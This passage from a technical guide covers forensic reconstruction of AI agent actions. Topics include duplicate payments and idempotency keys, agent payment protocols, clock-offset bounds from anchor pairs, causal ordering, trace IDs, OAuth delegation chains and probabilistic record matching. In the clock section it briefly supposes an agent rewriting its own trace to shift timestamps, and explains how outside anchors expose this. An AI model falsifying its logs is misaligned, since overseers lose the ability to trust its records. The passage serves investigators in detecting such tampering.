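A client can stop waiting for a payment that then succeeds, as with the hotel's cancellations. An *idempotency key* is a label the client attaches to a request so the processor can recognise a repeat. The processor saves the result under the key and returns that result if the key arrives again.

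Suppose the processor approves the trader's payment, but its reply gets lost:

| Time | Event | Without a key | With the key canopy-731 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:20:05 | Harness asks to pay $480 | Processor creates pay_1 | Processor creates pay_1 and saves it under the key |
| 16:20:35 | Harness stops waiting | pay_1 stands | pay_1 stands |
| 16:20:40 | Harness sends the request again | Processor creates pay_2 | Processor returns pay_1 |
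| | Total charged | $960 | $480 |

The agent trace looks almost the same with or without an idempotency key, showing one timeout followed by one success. Without a key, the trace contains only pay_2, because the reply about pay_1 never arrived. An investigator who looked up only that identifier would miss the duplicate payment, so searching the processor's records by card, amount and time is better. With a key, the processor may have logged two requests for a single payment, which an investigator could mistake for two payments.

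The key prevents duplicate charges only if the harness creates it once per purchase and reuses it for every attempt. If the harness makes a new key for each tool call and the model retries after the timeout, the processor will treat the second call as a new purchase. Two different keys are therefore weak evidence that anybody wanted two canopies. Processors also discard keys after a while, so a very late retry may create a second charge even with the same key.

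Keys also protect only the request that carries them. Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* describes an optional key for requests to create a payment token, which substitutes for the card's details. The key prevents a repeated request from creating a second token, but the later request to charge the card needs its own protection against duplication. If a client reuses a key with different details, such as a new amount, the server returns a conflict error. The sample reply includes the key, which would help an investigator link the token to the request that created it.

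### How AP2 signs a purchase

Card payments do not routinely carry information about what the customer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Several new schemes try to add it. The most detailed is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google developed. It uses signed authorisations called *mandates*, one for the basket and one for the payment. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes how an agent can buy something while the user is away. For the canopy, this would work as follows:

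1. The agent drafts limits, such as either of two canopies, from one named shop, for at most $500.
2. The trader approves them on a *trusted surface*, a screen controlled by ordinary code and not by a language model. This produces two signed *open* mandates, which contain the limits and the agent's public key.
3. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs the basket's contents and price.
4. The agent signs two *closed* mandates for this purchase. Both contain a hash of the shop's signed basket.
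5. The shop checks the basket against the trader's limits, and the company that supplies the card credentials checks the payment.
6. The shop and its processor return signed receipts. Each contains a hash of the matching closed mandate, and the shop's also has an order number.

If the trader is present, they see the final basket and approve the closed mandates directly.

In a dispute, an investigator can recompute the hashes to confirm that the mandates, basket and receipts belong together. But AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* leaves retention periods for these records to others and has no automatic way to retrieve them. The shop is the outside source for the basket mandate, and the processor, the card network or the supplier of the card credentials may have the payment mandate.

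The shop's copy of the mandate may also omit some of what the trader approved. To protect privacy, the agent shows each party only the limits it needs to check. The shop's copy might list the $480 canopy but not the cheaper one the trader had also allowed. An investigator who gets the full mandate from the agent's side can check it against the hashes in the shop's signed copy.

In one version of the scheme, the company that provides the agent creates the "user's" signature with its own key. The mandate is then only that company's statement that the trader agreed, which is weaker evidence if the company is a party to the dispute.

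AP2 has a rule that could prevent a double purchase after a timeout. The agent may not present another open mandate until it has received a receipt rejecting the previous one. However, the rule works only if the agent's software follows it, so an investigator should still look for a second receipt.

Older records may follow an earlier design, which DeepLearning.AI's *Agents of Commerce* describes as having three mandates, one each for the user's intent, the cart and the payment. Each current mandate includes its type and version, which an investigator should check first.

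### The other payment schemes

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) is an open standard created by Stripe, OpenAI and Meta, according to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*. Its payment token works with one merchant and one checkout session, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. The maximum is in the currency's smallest unit, so 48000 means $480. These limits restrict the agent's spending but don't record what the user asked for. The basket is in the separate checkout record, which in one Stripe example includes the buyer's name, the items and the total.

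Checkout.com's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes a beta version in which AI platforms must sign each token request using HMAC, a method in which both sides have the same secret key. Checkout.com can therefore tell that the request came from the platform, but an outsider could not rule out that Checkout.com produced the signature itself.

Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent, which links three layers of signatures. The card's provider vouches for the user's device key, the user's device signs the purchase or the limits on it, and, if the user is away, the agent signs the final purchase. Fourez (2026) writes in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that the record captures the consumer's specific instructions and lets all parties resolve disputes "quickly and fairly".

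Mastercard's draft specification, *Verifiable Intent* (2026), explains that software can enforce limits on the amount, payee and merchant, but that descriptions such as brand, colour and size are only for information. If the trader asked for a green canopy and the agent bought a red one, the purchase could still pass the automatic checks. The specification does not cover dispute resolution.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses signed web requests like those in Web Bot Auth. These requests let a merchant recognise an approved agent and tell whether it is browsing or paying. They are good evidence of whose agent visited the shop, but they are not a signed record of what the customer wanted.

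| | AP2 | ACP | Verifiable Intent | Trusted Agent Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | Approved limits or final basket | Only limits on the payment token | Approved limits or final purchase | Whether the agent is browsing or paying |
| Agent | Its public key, if the user is away | The platform's credentials | Its public key, if the user is away | A key that identifies an approved agent |
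| Basket | Signed by the shop | In the checkout record | Signed by the shop | Not in the signature |
| Status in late 2026 | Version 0.2 | Specification dated April 17, 2026 | Draft 0.1, published in March | Visa is working to connect it with other schemes |

The schemes are beginning to converge. Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. In April, the alliance announced that it would use AP2 and Verifiable Intent as the starting point for its own specifications (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Members from Visa and Mastercard chair its payments group. In September, McConvey (2026) reported a separate effort by Ant International, Visa and Mastercard to make agentic protocols interoperable.

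Budgets that last for weeks are still a problem. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to spend up to $300 a month on groceries. Its fourth purchase could exceed the limit even though the card credentials are valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. An investigator would have to add up every purchase made under the same authorisation, perhaps from several shops.

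EMVCo (2026), the body that maintains technical standards for card payments, has proposed a shared service where companies could register and look up what a customer authorised. The draft was open for comment until September 30. EMVCo is also considering a standard signal that an agent took part in a payment, but has not committed to one.

### Who decided to buy the canopy

A valid payment record is strong evidence that the issuer approved $480 for the shop, but much weaker evidence that the trader wanted this canopy. If the trader approved a limit of $500 and the agent chose a canopy too wide for the stall, every signature would still be valid and every limit met. To find out what the trader had asked for, an investigator would need the original conversation, which the mandates don't contain.

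It can also be unclear whether the trader or the agent placed the order. An AP2 mandate signed with the agent's key is good evidence that the agent's software completed the purchase. If the trader signed the final basket, the record shows an approval but not who chose the goods. If an agent uses a saved card in the trader's browser, there may be no mandate, so a missing mandate is not evidence that a person clicked "buy".

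If the trader's device signed the open mandates at 16:10, ten minutes before the payment, that would be good evidence against the trader's claim that they never approved a purchase. They could still be right that they never approved one this broad.

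## Putting records from different clocks on one timeline

The dispute over the canopy could depend on whether the trader signed the spending limits before the issuer approved the payment. The trader's device recorded the signature at 16:10, and the issuer recorded the approval at 16:20:05. If the device's clock was 15 minutes slow, the trader signed at about 16:25, after the approval. An investigator can't order the two events from these times without knowing how far apart the clocks were.

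### Why two logs disagree about the time

| Source of error | Example | Effect on the difference between the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | One clock is ahead of the other | Constant |
| Drift | One clock runs slightly faster | Grows with time |
| Time zone | One log uses UTC and the other local time | Usually a whole number of hours |
| Rounding | One log drops fractions of a second | Up to a second |
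| Different moments | One log marks the start of a request and the other its end | As long as the request took |

The *clock offset* is the outside system's clock reading minus the agent's at the same moment. If two logs differ by 3,642 seconds, the likely cause is a one-hour time zone difference (3,600 seconds) plus a clock offset of 42 seconds. When clocks go back in autumn, one hour of local time occurs twice, so a log without a time zone can contain two different moments labelled 01:30.

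The source of error in the last row of the table is often the largest, and correcting the clocks doesn't remove it. A timestamp can mark the start or end of a request, a database commit, or the moment a record reached the log. A commit may come well after the first deletion in the transaction.

### Bounding the offset with anchor pairs

An *anchor pair* is one action that the investigator has securely identified in both the agent trace and an outside record, for example by a shared request ID. Suppose the agent sends a request at time s and gets the reply at time r, both on its own clock. The server stamps the event with time t on its clock. The offset then has limits:

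1. The event happened after the agent sent the request and before it got the reply. On the agent's clock, the event's time x is therefore between s and r.
2. The offset is t − x.
3. Since x is at most r, the offset is at least t − r. Since x is at least s, the offset is at most t − s.

So t − r ≤ offset ≤ t − s. The range is as wide as the round-trip time, and the bounds hold even if the request and the reply took different times to travel.

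Here are three invented anchor pairs from one run:

| Pair | Sent (s) | Reply (r) | Server's time (t) | Lowest offset (t − r) | Highest offset (t − s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00:00.0 | 14:00:01.2 | 14:00:43.0 | 41.8 s | 43.0 s |
| 2 | 14:01:10.0 | 14:01:10.6 | 14:01:52.5 | 41.9 s | 42.5 s |
| 3 | 14:10:00.0 | 14:10:02.0 | 14:10:44.1 | 42.1 s | 44.1 s |

If the offset stayed the same for these ten minutes, it must fall within the limits from all three pairs, so it is between 42.1 seconds, the highest lower limit, and 42.5 seconds, the lowest upper limit. Pair 3 had the slowest round trip but still sets the lower limit, because the server happened to stamp that event near the end. Slow pairs are worth including because a correct one can never widen the range.

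Cristian (1989), in *Probabilistic clock synchronization*, proved a similar bound for a computer that asks another for the time. His bound is tighter because it accounts for the minimum time a message takes to travel. If messages between the agent and this server take at least 0.05 seconds each way, the range narrows to between 42.15 and 42.45 seconds.

Suppose the server's log contains an unexplained deletion at 14:06:00.0. Subtracting the offset of 42.1 to 42.5 seconds puts the deletion between 14:05:17.5 and 14:05:17.9 on the agent's clock. The agent trace has clean-up commands at 14:05:17.2 and 14:05:18.4. Both seem to precede the deletion by more than 40 seconds before the correction, but only the earlier one could have caused it once the clocks are aligned.

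Whole-second timestamps would make this conclusion impossible. If the server drops fractions of a second, a recorded time of 14:01:52 could be any time from then until 14:01:53, so the upper limit for each pair becomes t + 1 − s. The three pairs then give an offset between 42 and 43 seconds. If the agent's log drops fractions too, the range widens to between 41 and 43 seconds. The deletion could then have happened any time from 14:05:17 to 14:05:20 on the agent's clock, and either command could have caused it.

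Some records supply only one of the two limits:

- When a harness times out, r is the moment it stopped waiting, and the server may have acted later. Only the upper limit, t − s, is safe. The hotel's cancellations, which finished 13 seconds after the timeout, are an example.
- An email from the agent also gives only an upper limit, because the recipient's server stamps it after the agent sends it.
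- A notification from a service to the agent gives only a lower limit, t − r, because the service stamps it before the agent receives it.

An email and a notification can together limit the offset from both sides, provided the same outside clock stamped them.

### When the bounds do not overlap

Suppose a fourth pair has s = 15:00:00.0, r = 15:00:00.4 and t = 15:00:43.6. The offset would then be between 43.2 and 43.6 seconds, which doesn't overlap with the earlier range of 42.1 to 42.5. Either one clock drifted or was reset, or the investigator matched two records of different actions.

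A reset or a false match is more likely here than clock drift. Drift would have had to increase the offset by at least 0.7 seconds in the 59 minutes since pair 2, or about 17 seconds a day, which is fast for a computer clock. Cristian gives a typical error for quartz clocks of about one part in a million, or less than a tenth of a second a day. *Multi-level Multi-core Distributed Traces Synchronization* (Poirier, 2009) reports faster drift between two real computers, of 2.7 to 3.0 seconds a day.

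More pairs from around 15:00 could show whether the clock was reset or the fourth pair is a false match. They should agree with the fourth pair if the clock was reset, and with the first three if the fourth is a false match. Overlapping bounds don't prove that every match is correct, though, because a false match with a slow round trip may have bounds wide enough to overlap almost any others.

When drift is plausible, the investigator can replace the constant offset with a straight line, offset = α + βx, where x is the time since the first pairs. Each pair limits how high or low the line can be at that moment. Suppose the offset was between 42.1 and 42.5 seconds at 14:00, and new pairs put it between 43.3 and 43.7 seconds at 02:00 the next morning. The highest and lowest lines that fit both ranges give these limits:

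| Time on the agent's clock | Lowest offset | Highest offset | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 42.1 s | 42.5 s | 0.4 s |
| 20:00 | 42.7 s | 43.1 s | 0.4 s |
| 02:00 | 43.3 s | 43.7 s | 0.4 s |
| 14:00 the next day | 44.1 s | 45.3 s | 1.2 s |

The range stays narrow between the two sets of anchor pairs but is three times as wide 12 hours after the second set. An investigator should therefore look for anchor pairs on both sides of a gap.

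With hundreds of pairs, software can find the extreme lines. *Accurate Offline Synchronization of Distributed Traces Using Kernel-Level Events*, by Poirier, Roy and Dagenais, describes a method that does this for network messages between two machines and gives strict limits on the error. Ordinary linear regression is a poor substitute because it cannot supply those limits, although its estimate for the paper's two computers, a drift of 2.95 seconds a day, was within them. Eclipse's *Trace synchronization* describes a current tool for the same job. The tool needs detailed network events from both machines, which an outside company is unlikely to have recorded, so an investigator will usually have to use a few anchor pairs.

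A straight line fits only while nothing adjusts either clock. Many computers regularly correct their clocks over the network, and each correction can cause a jump or change the slope. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Incident-response without NTP* recommends correcting the timestamps in short critical periods separately, because one simple formula is unlikely to fit several months of logs.

Automatic clock correction can also go wrong. In *Time, Causality, and Observability Failures in Distributed AI Inference Systems*, Sharma, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran a language model on a chain of machines in one rack. They set the clocks by hand, but automatic time services sometimes reintroduced offsets of more than 600 milliseconds. They then turned those services off and added known errors to one machine's timestamps. Errors of up to 3 milliseconds caused no problems. At 5 milliseconds, some messages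 appeared to arrive before the machine had sent them, although the system still worked normally and its outputs were correct.

The threshold depends on how long messages take to travel. Messages usually take longer over the internet than within a rack, so somewhat larger clock errors would leave their order intact. But an error of 42 seconds could reverse the order of most of an agent's actions.

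### Ordering events by cause

A message can't arrive before somebody sends it, whatever the clocks show. Lamport, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), used this to define an order that needs no clocks. Event a *happened before* event b in any of these cases:

- Both occurred in the same process (a single sequence of steps), and a came earlier in it.
- a was the sending of a message, and b was its receipt.
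- A chain of such links leads from a to b.

Lamport calls two events *concurrent* if neither happened before the other. Neither event could have affected the other, but they may have occurred at different times.

An agent's run contains many such links. The harness can't send a tool result to the model before it receives the result. If an agent's message contains the application number 5512, the website must have created that number before the agent wrote the message. A Git commit must be newer than its parent, regardless of the dates recorded on them.

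The same reasoning could settle the dispute over the canopy. If the shop's saved copy of the payment mandates includes the trader's signed limits, and the shop checked them before taking the payment, then the trader signed before the payment, whatever the device's clock showed.

Other events have to stay unordered. Suppose the agent started two sub-agents, and one ran the clean-up command that deleted a file and the other emailed a customer. Both events happened after the agent started the sub-agents and before it received their reports. The sub-agents exchanged no messages, so an investigator can't use cause and effect to order the deletion and the email. If the corrected times also overlap, the investigator can't tell which came first. Even if the deleted file was attached to the email, this would prove only that somebody copied the file before it was deleted, because the sub-agent could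 have sent the copy afterwards.

Clocks can order concurrent events, but according to Heinzl and Nissl's 2026 survey of intrusion detection, also titled *SoK*, the order is guaranteed only if the two timestamps differ by more than the sum of the two clocks' possible errors. The survey found no stated limit on clock error for current detectors that use records of what programs did to files and other programs. An investigator who uses such a detector should therefore check any order it gives for events on different machines.

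*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running agents, treats each timestamp as an interval and uses recorded causal links to order events whose intervals overlap. In its example, a clock difference makes a permission check appear later than the action that depended on it. Without the causal link, the agent would appear to have acted without permission.

Lamport also showed how to record some of this information as numbers. Each process keeps a counter, called a *logical clock*, which goes up with every event. Each message carries the sender's count, and the receiver moves its own counter past that number. A cause therefore always has a lower number than its effect. But a lower number doesn't show that one event caused another, since the two may be unrelated and the lower-numbered event may even have occurred later.

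*AEP* (2026), a protocol for communication between agents, uses logical clocks as the main time base for its evidence and ordinary clocks only for network timeouts. This could help order messages among agents that follow the protocol. Investigators would still need anchor pairs for records from websites or mail providers that don't follow it.

One event can also cause another through a channel that no log records. In Lamport's example, somebody makes a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who makes another request on a different computer. The system has no record of the call, so it may order the friend's request first. A similar gap appears when an operator reads an agent's draft and then sends it from their own account. The absence of a logged connection between two events is therefore only weak evidence that they were unrelated.

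### Forensic studies of wrong clocks

Buchholz and Tjaden (2007) repeatedly checked the clocks of over 8,000 web servers for more than six months and found that only about 74% were within 10 seconds of UTC. The figure is a poor estimate for today's servers because automatic time-setting may have improved since then, but it is still a good reason to test a website's clock before relying on it.

Investigators can sometimes work out how a clock behaved in the past from records already on the computer. In *A correlation method for establishing provenance of timestamps in digital evidence*, Schatz, Mohay and Clark (2006) compared a computer's browser records with the log of a proxy, a server that passes on web requests, and found that real clocks did not behave as investigators commonly assumed. The method depends on someone having kept the proxy's log.

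Vanini, Hargreaves and colleagues (2024) found usable times from outside clocks stored on the computer itself, as they report in *Was the clock correct?*. They call a record with both a local time and a reliable outside time a *time anchor*. In one experiment, they set a virtual machine's clock back by 2 hours 55 minutes and searched Google. Chrome had saved the web servers' times alongside the computer's own. Comparing them gave a clock error of about 2 hours 55 minutes from the cache and 2 hours 54 minutes from the browsing history.

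Some apparent anchors were wrong. When the researchers refreshed a page, its address could still contain the time of the original visit. Some servers' times were hours or days off, perhaps because they marked when somebody had uploaded a file. An agent's browser could contain the same false anchors, so an investigator should compare anchors from several different sites.

Good anchors also don't prove that the clock was right between them. Suppose a file is stamped 10:02, with anchors shortly before and after that time. The user might really have opened it at 15:02, after setting the clock back five hours. Vanini and colleagues therefore recommend looking for other signs of a clock change. In a second experiment, Windows logged when they set the clock back and when the time service corrected it. The two entries give changes of 3 hours, 53 minutes and 55 seconds, and 3 hours, 53 minutes and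 55.7 seconds.

Record numbers can reveal a clock reset even when no entry records it. *The Reliability Of Clocks As Digital Evidence Under Low Voltage Conditions* (Sandvik, 2018) describes a Norwegian court case in which a phone's clock had gone back 24 hours. The evidence was a database whose entry numbers kept rising while its timestamps went back. An agent trace with numbered entries allows the same check. If entry 220 has an earlier time than entry 219, the clock probably went back, unless the harness writes several logs at once.

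Dreier, Vanini and colleagues (*Beyond timestamps*, 2024) built a tool that combines record numbers, line positions and timestamps. It keeps each type of information on its own timeline and links the timelines only through records that contain two types, such as a browser visit with both a number and a time. The result is a partial order like Lamport's, so events without a link stay unordered. The researchers argue that record numbers are harder to fake than timestamps because someone who changes a timestamp may not know the record numbers exist.

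A more formal approach is to propose a history for the clock and try to refute it. Willassen, in *Hypothesis-Based Investigation of Digital Timestamps* (2008), subtracts the supposed clock error from every timestamp and checks whether any effect still comes before its cause. In his example, an event stamped February 9, 2003 had to precede one stamped December 12, 2002, so the clock can't have been right all along. He also looks for timestamps the clock could not have produced under the proposed history. If someone proposes that a clock jumped from 10:00 straight to 11:00 and never went back, a file stamped 10:30 refutes the proposal.

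These tests can show that a clock history is wrong, but they can't prove that it is right. Heinzl and Nissl add that a forged sequence of times can be consistent. An agent that can rewrite its whole trace could shift every entry by an hour, and the order would still look normal. Anchor pairs with an outside record would reveal the shift, because the agent couldn't change the other clock.

### Reporting corrected times

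An investigator should keep every original time exactly as recorded and put the corrected time in a separate column, as an interval. Other people can then repeat the correction if somebody finds a better anchor pair or a false match. In this example, the mail provider's clock is between 3.2 and 3.9 seconds ahead of the agent's:

| Event | Original time | Time on the agent's clock |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent sends the clean-up command | 14:05:17.2 UTC | 14:05:17.2 |
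| Server deletes the file | 14:06:00.0 UTC | 14:05:17.5 to 14:05:17.9 |
| Mail provider accepts the email | 15:05:21.3 UTC+1 | 14:05:17.4 to 14:05:18.1 |

The deletion came 0.3 to 0.7 seconds after the command. The email also came after the command, but its interval overlaps with the deletion's, so the order of the two is unknown. The report should say so, because readers may otherwise assume that the rows are listed in the order the events happened.

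The report should also list the anchor pairs behind each interval and state what moment each original timestamp marks. The agent's clock is only a common reference. Anchor pairs show how far apart two clocks are, but not which one is right, so converting the intervals to true UTC would require a clock with a measured error.

Dreier and colleagues note that mainstream timeline tools don't support intervals, and that some apply one correction to a whole timeline. A single correction would give wrong times for any clock that drifted or was reset during the run.

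## Matching records that use different identifiers

Corrected times can narrow down which tool call caused a deletion, but several runs may have made calls in the same second. To choose between them, an investigator needs something that appears in both the agent trace and the outside record, preferably a shared identifier. Without one, the investigator has to combine weaker evidence, such as an address and a file name, and estimate how likely the match is to be correct.

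### Exact links

| Identifier | Who creates it | How it reaches other companies | Where investigators lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request ID | Usually the service that receives the request | In the reply to the caller | Timeouts, or a harness that discards reply headers |
| Trace ID | The first program in the chain that supports tracing | In each request, if every program passes it on | Queues, background jobs, services that start a new trace |
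| Resource name | The resource's owner or the service | In any request that names the resource | Renaming, or reuse of the name after a deletion |
| Commit hash | Git, from the commit's contents | In every copy of the project | Rebasing and squash merging, which create new commits |
| Message-ID | The sending program or its mail server | With the email, and in replies | Sending services that replace it |

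A request ID usually covers only one step. Middleware, a monitoring company, notes that each service often generates its own ID and doesn't pass it on. In the hotel's cancellation, the gateway logged request 7 and the booking company logged req_81. An investigator can match those entries exactly only if the gateway or the MCP server behind it saved both IDs.

A resource name identifies what changed, but not which request changed it. If two runs worked on the bucket q3-reports, you can't tell them apart by its name.

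### Following a trace ID between companies

Trace context keeps one number for the whole chain of requests. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard, defines a header with four parts: a version, a 32-character trace ID that stays the same throughout, a 16-character parent ID that changes at each step, and some flags. The hotel's call might look like this, with invented and shortened IDs:

| Request | Trace ID | Parent ID |
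|---|---|---|
| Harness to MCP server | 4e1c…a7 | 11d0…02 |
| MCP server to booking company | 4e1c…a7 | 83fb…5c |
| Booking company's background job to its refund service | 902a…e1 | 6c47…90 |

The first two requests have the same trace ID, so they belong together regardless of their timestamps. The third has a new trace ID because the booking company's queue did not store the original. An investigator can still connect it to the others if the company logged job_55 both when it accepted the job and when it ran the job.

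Breaks in a trace can be hard to notice. In an example from OpenObserve, a request passes through six services and a queue, and a monitoring tool may show it as one connected trace or as six unrelated pieces.

The W3C standard requires programs to forward the header, but lets them start a new trace for privacy, for example when they deal with an outside company. The trace ID may therefore disappear at the company boundary, where an investigator needs it most. A flag in the header indicates whether the caller may have recorded the request, but each service decides what to record, so some services may have no record of a request that carried a trace ID.

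The standard covers only web requests. Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation puts the same values in each message's `_meta` field. The protocol's Ruby library passes them unchanged to the server's code, according to MCP's *Server Context*, but something still has to copy them into the server's own requests to other services. IBM's ContextForge gateway copies them automatically for the MCP servers it calls.

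The caller supplies the trace ID, and W3C warns that an attacker could forge one that collides with another trace. A matching trace ID is good evidence in an ordinary failure but weaker if the agent or someone else had a reason to mislead.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

Two harnesses can both use OpenTelemetry and still record the same tool call under different field names. The project is developing common names for operations such as invoking an agent or executing a tool. In June 2026, it moved these conventions and those for MCP to a separate repository so they could develop faster, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026). As of August 21, the repository had no official release and still labelled the conventions "Development", according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026).

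OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* told makers of existing software not to change the version of the conventions they use by default, so investigators should expect to find several versions in use at once. Recording prompts and outputs is optional. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, warns that vendors' own field names tie users to one monitoring product. Even a compliant trace may contain little about outside effects, since the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) found few formats that cover both an agent's steps and the changes they cause in other systems.

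On October 30, OpenTelemetry (2026) announced version 1.0 of a tool that monitors Linux programs without changes to their source code. According to Datadog, the tool can now add trace IDs to logs that those programs already write. This could help operators match records from their own older systems, but not from websites that belong to someone else.

### From a run to a principal

Cloud and database records often identify a principal but not a run. The two are connected by a chain: a run starts a process, the process uses a credential, the credential belongs to a session, and the session belongs to a principal. In the invented case, the run started cleanup.py, which used the temporary key ending in 7Q, in the session run-0417 of AgentRole. Each link needs its own evidence:

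| Link | Record that can establish it | How the link can break |
|---|---|---|
| Run to process | The harness's list of processes, with the machine and start times | Sub-agents share a process, or the machine reuses a process number |
| Process to credential | The machine's record of which program requested or loaded the key | Several programs read the same key file |
| Credential to session | The cloud provider's log of issued credentials | A permanent key has no session |
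| Session to principal | The same log | Many runs use the same principal |

Suppose 12 runs share one *service account*, an account for programs, with one permanent key. The outside record matches all 12 runs, so the investigator has to compare other fields, such as the time.

Network address translation lets many machines share one public address, so the address in a web server's log may not identify the machine that made a request. To find that machine, the investigator needs the log of the device that did the translation. That log may contain hundreds of connections from the same second, and the *port*, a number that distinguishes connections from one address, is often the only way to tell them apart. The default nginx log format omits the client's port, so even a complete translation log may leave several possible machines.

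Records are even harder to match to sub-agents, because several may share one process and one key. The harness's log may then be the only record that distinguishes them, and if the gap is in that log, it may be impossible to tell which sub-agent acted.

The chain can also lead to the right run but the wrong user's instructions. *Auditable Agents* (2026) points out that when one agent serves several users through shared storage, it can apply one user's data to another user's task even without an attacker.

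### What a delegated token preserves

OAuth is a standard that lets a program use a service on a person's behalf. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) defines an extension in which a program trades one access token for another that works at the next service. With *impersonation*, the new token identifies only the person, say Dana, so the next service can't distinguish the agent from her. With *delegation*, the new token identifies Dana as the subject and includes an *actor claim* that identifies the agent.

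Suppose Dana's agent calls a booking tool, which exchanges the token again before it calls a payment service:

| Who uses the token | Subject | Current actor | Earlier actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | dana | hotel-agent | None |
| The booking tool | dana | booking-tool | hotel-agent |

The payment service receives its request from the booking tool, but the token still records that the agent took part. If the service logs the token's claims, an investigator can separate Dana's own payments from those that programs made for her.

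The token may still not identify the run, because every run of that agent could use the name hotel-agent. The operator can fix this by giving each run its own identity. Counting the actors in the list can also overstate how many programs were involved, because a program that exchanges a token twice may appear twice.

The company that issues the tokens decides whether to identify an actor in them. Services must ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request, so they have little reason to log those actors. The exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, so the issuer's log is important for connecting them.

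The draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing standards have no consistent way to represent agents that act for people across organisations. Another draft, *SPICE-ACTOR-CHAINS* (IETF, 2026), finds no standard way to preserve and check the full chain of actors over several token exchanges. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six ways to do so. Some disclose only part of the chain, so a service's log might still omit the agent.

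### Grouping records before matching them

One action can leave several records, and several actions can share one:

| Pattern | Agent trace | Outside log | What connects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | One call, if a software library retries by itself | Two or more requests | An idempotency key, or identical contents |
| Redirect | One page fetch | One line for each address | The address in the redirect, if either side saved it |
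| Pagination | One call for a list | One request for each page of results | The page number or marker in each request |
| Batch | 40 separate changes | One request | The list of items in the request |
| Queued job | One call | An acceptance, then later work under another account | The job number |

Suppose an agent makes one call for a list of 1,150 customers, and the service returns 100 at a time. The list takes 12 requests, and one retry makes 13, so the service logs 13 lines for one call. An investigator who matched only one line to the call would have 12 left over and might look for a second run that never happened. Grouping the 13 lines before matching them avoids this mistake.

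### Estimating a match without a shared identifier

Suppose a storage service's log records a file deletion, but the entry shares no identifier with any trace. After correcting the clocks, the investigator finds 201 tool calls, from several runs, that could have caused the deletion. If exactly one of them did and nothing else distinguishes them, the odds that any given call was responsible are 1 to 200.

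Statisticians face the same problem when they link records about people. The usual method comes from a 1969 paper by Fellegi and Sunter. The UK's justice ministry uses it to find one person's records across prisons, probation and courts, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record*. The Ministry of Justice's *The Fellegi-Sunter model* explains that each field has two probabilities:

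- **m** is the chance that the field agrees when two records truly match. Errors and legitimate changes keep it below 1.
- **u** is the chance that the field agrees by coincidence when they don't match.

Each agreeing field multiplies the odds by m/u. Here is the calculation for one call that agrees with the deletion on three fields:

| Field | m | u | m/u | Odds so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | | | | 0.005 (1 to 200) |
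| Network address | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.5 | 0.0475 |
| Client string | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.98 | 0.094 |
| Resource name | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 | 8.46 |

Odds of 8.46 to 1 correspond to a probability of 8.46/9.46, or about 89%. The resource name contributes most because unrelated calls rarely mention the same file. The client string contributes little because half of all unrelated calls would have the same string.

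A field that disagrees multiplies the odds by (1 − m)/(1 − u). If the address had disagreed, the factor would be 0.05/0.90, and the probability would fall to about 5%. The Australian Bureau of Statistics gives missing fields a separate weight. If the address is equally likely to be missing from true and false matches, its absence leaves the odds unchanged, and the probability based on the other two fields is about 47%.

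The investigator can estimate m by counting how often each field agrees in anchor pairs, and u by counting how often it agrees in pairs of records that definitely belong to different actions. When u is low, a small error in it can change the match probability a lot. If unrelated calls mention the same file 3% of the time rather than 1%, the 89% probability falls to 74%.

The probability also depends on the starting odds. More anchor pairs might narrow the time window and cut the alternatives from 200 to 20, which would raise the probability to almost 99%. But if the action might be missing from every trace, the starting odds should be lower than 1 to 200.

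### When fields agree for the same reason

Multiplying the factors assumes that the fields agree or disagree independently, which the Ministry of Justice calls a key assumption. This assumption often fails for agents' records. Suppose every machine behind the network address runs the same client software. Once the address agrees, the client string will agree too, so it adds no evidence. Its factor should then be 1, which gives a probability of 81%.

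Now suppose all the runs behind that address also work on the same project. An unrelated call from there might mention the same file 20% of the time rather than 1%, so the factor for the resource name falls from 90 to 4.5. The probability then falls to 18%, although the same three fields still agree.

To avoid this, the investigator should estimate u for the combination of fields, using unrelated calls from the same address. If there are too few such calls, counting only the most informative of the related fields is safer.

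### Assigning records jointly

Scoring each pair of records separately can give probabilities that add up to more than 100%. If two of the 201 calls agreed with the deletion on all three fields, each would score 89%, though only one can have caused it. Scoring all the calls together gives each of those two a probability of about 47%, with the remaining 6% or so spread over the other 199.

A similar conflict arises with several outside records. Suppose there are two deletions and two calls, and each call caused one deletion. The table gives the product of the m/u factors for each pair:

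| | Call 1 | Call 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion A | 90 | 80 |
| Deletion B | 60 | 1 |

Call 1 is the best match for both deletions, A and B. An investigator who starts with the highest score would pair A with call 1, which leaves B with call 2, for a combined score of 90 × 1 = 90. Pairing A with call 2 and B with call 1 gives 80 × 60 = 4,800, so the second assignment is about 53 times as likely.

For hundreds of records, standard assignment software can find the best overall combination of matches. It should be allowed to leave records unmatched, because some calls fail before they reach the service and some outside records come from other runs. The method also works only if each call corresponds to one deletion, which is another reason to group retries and batches first.

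### Tests of automatic matching

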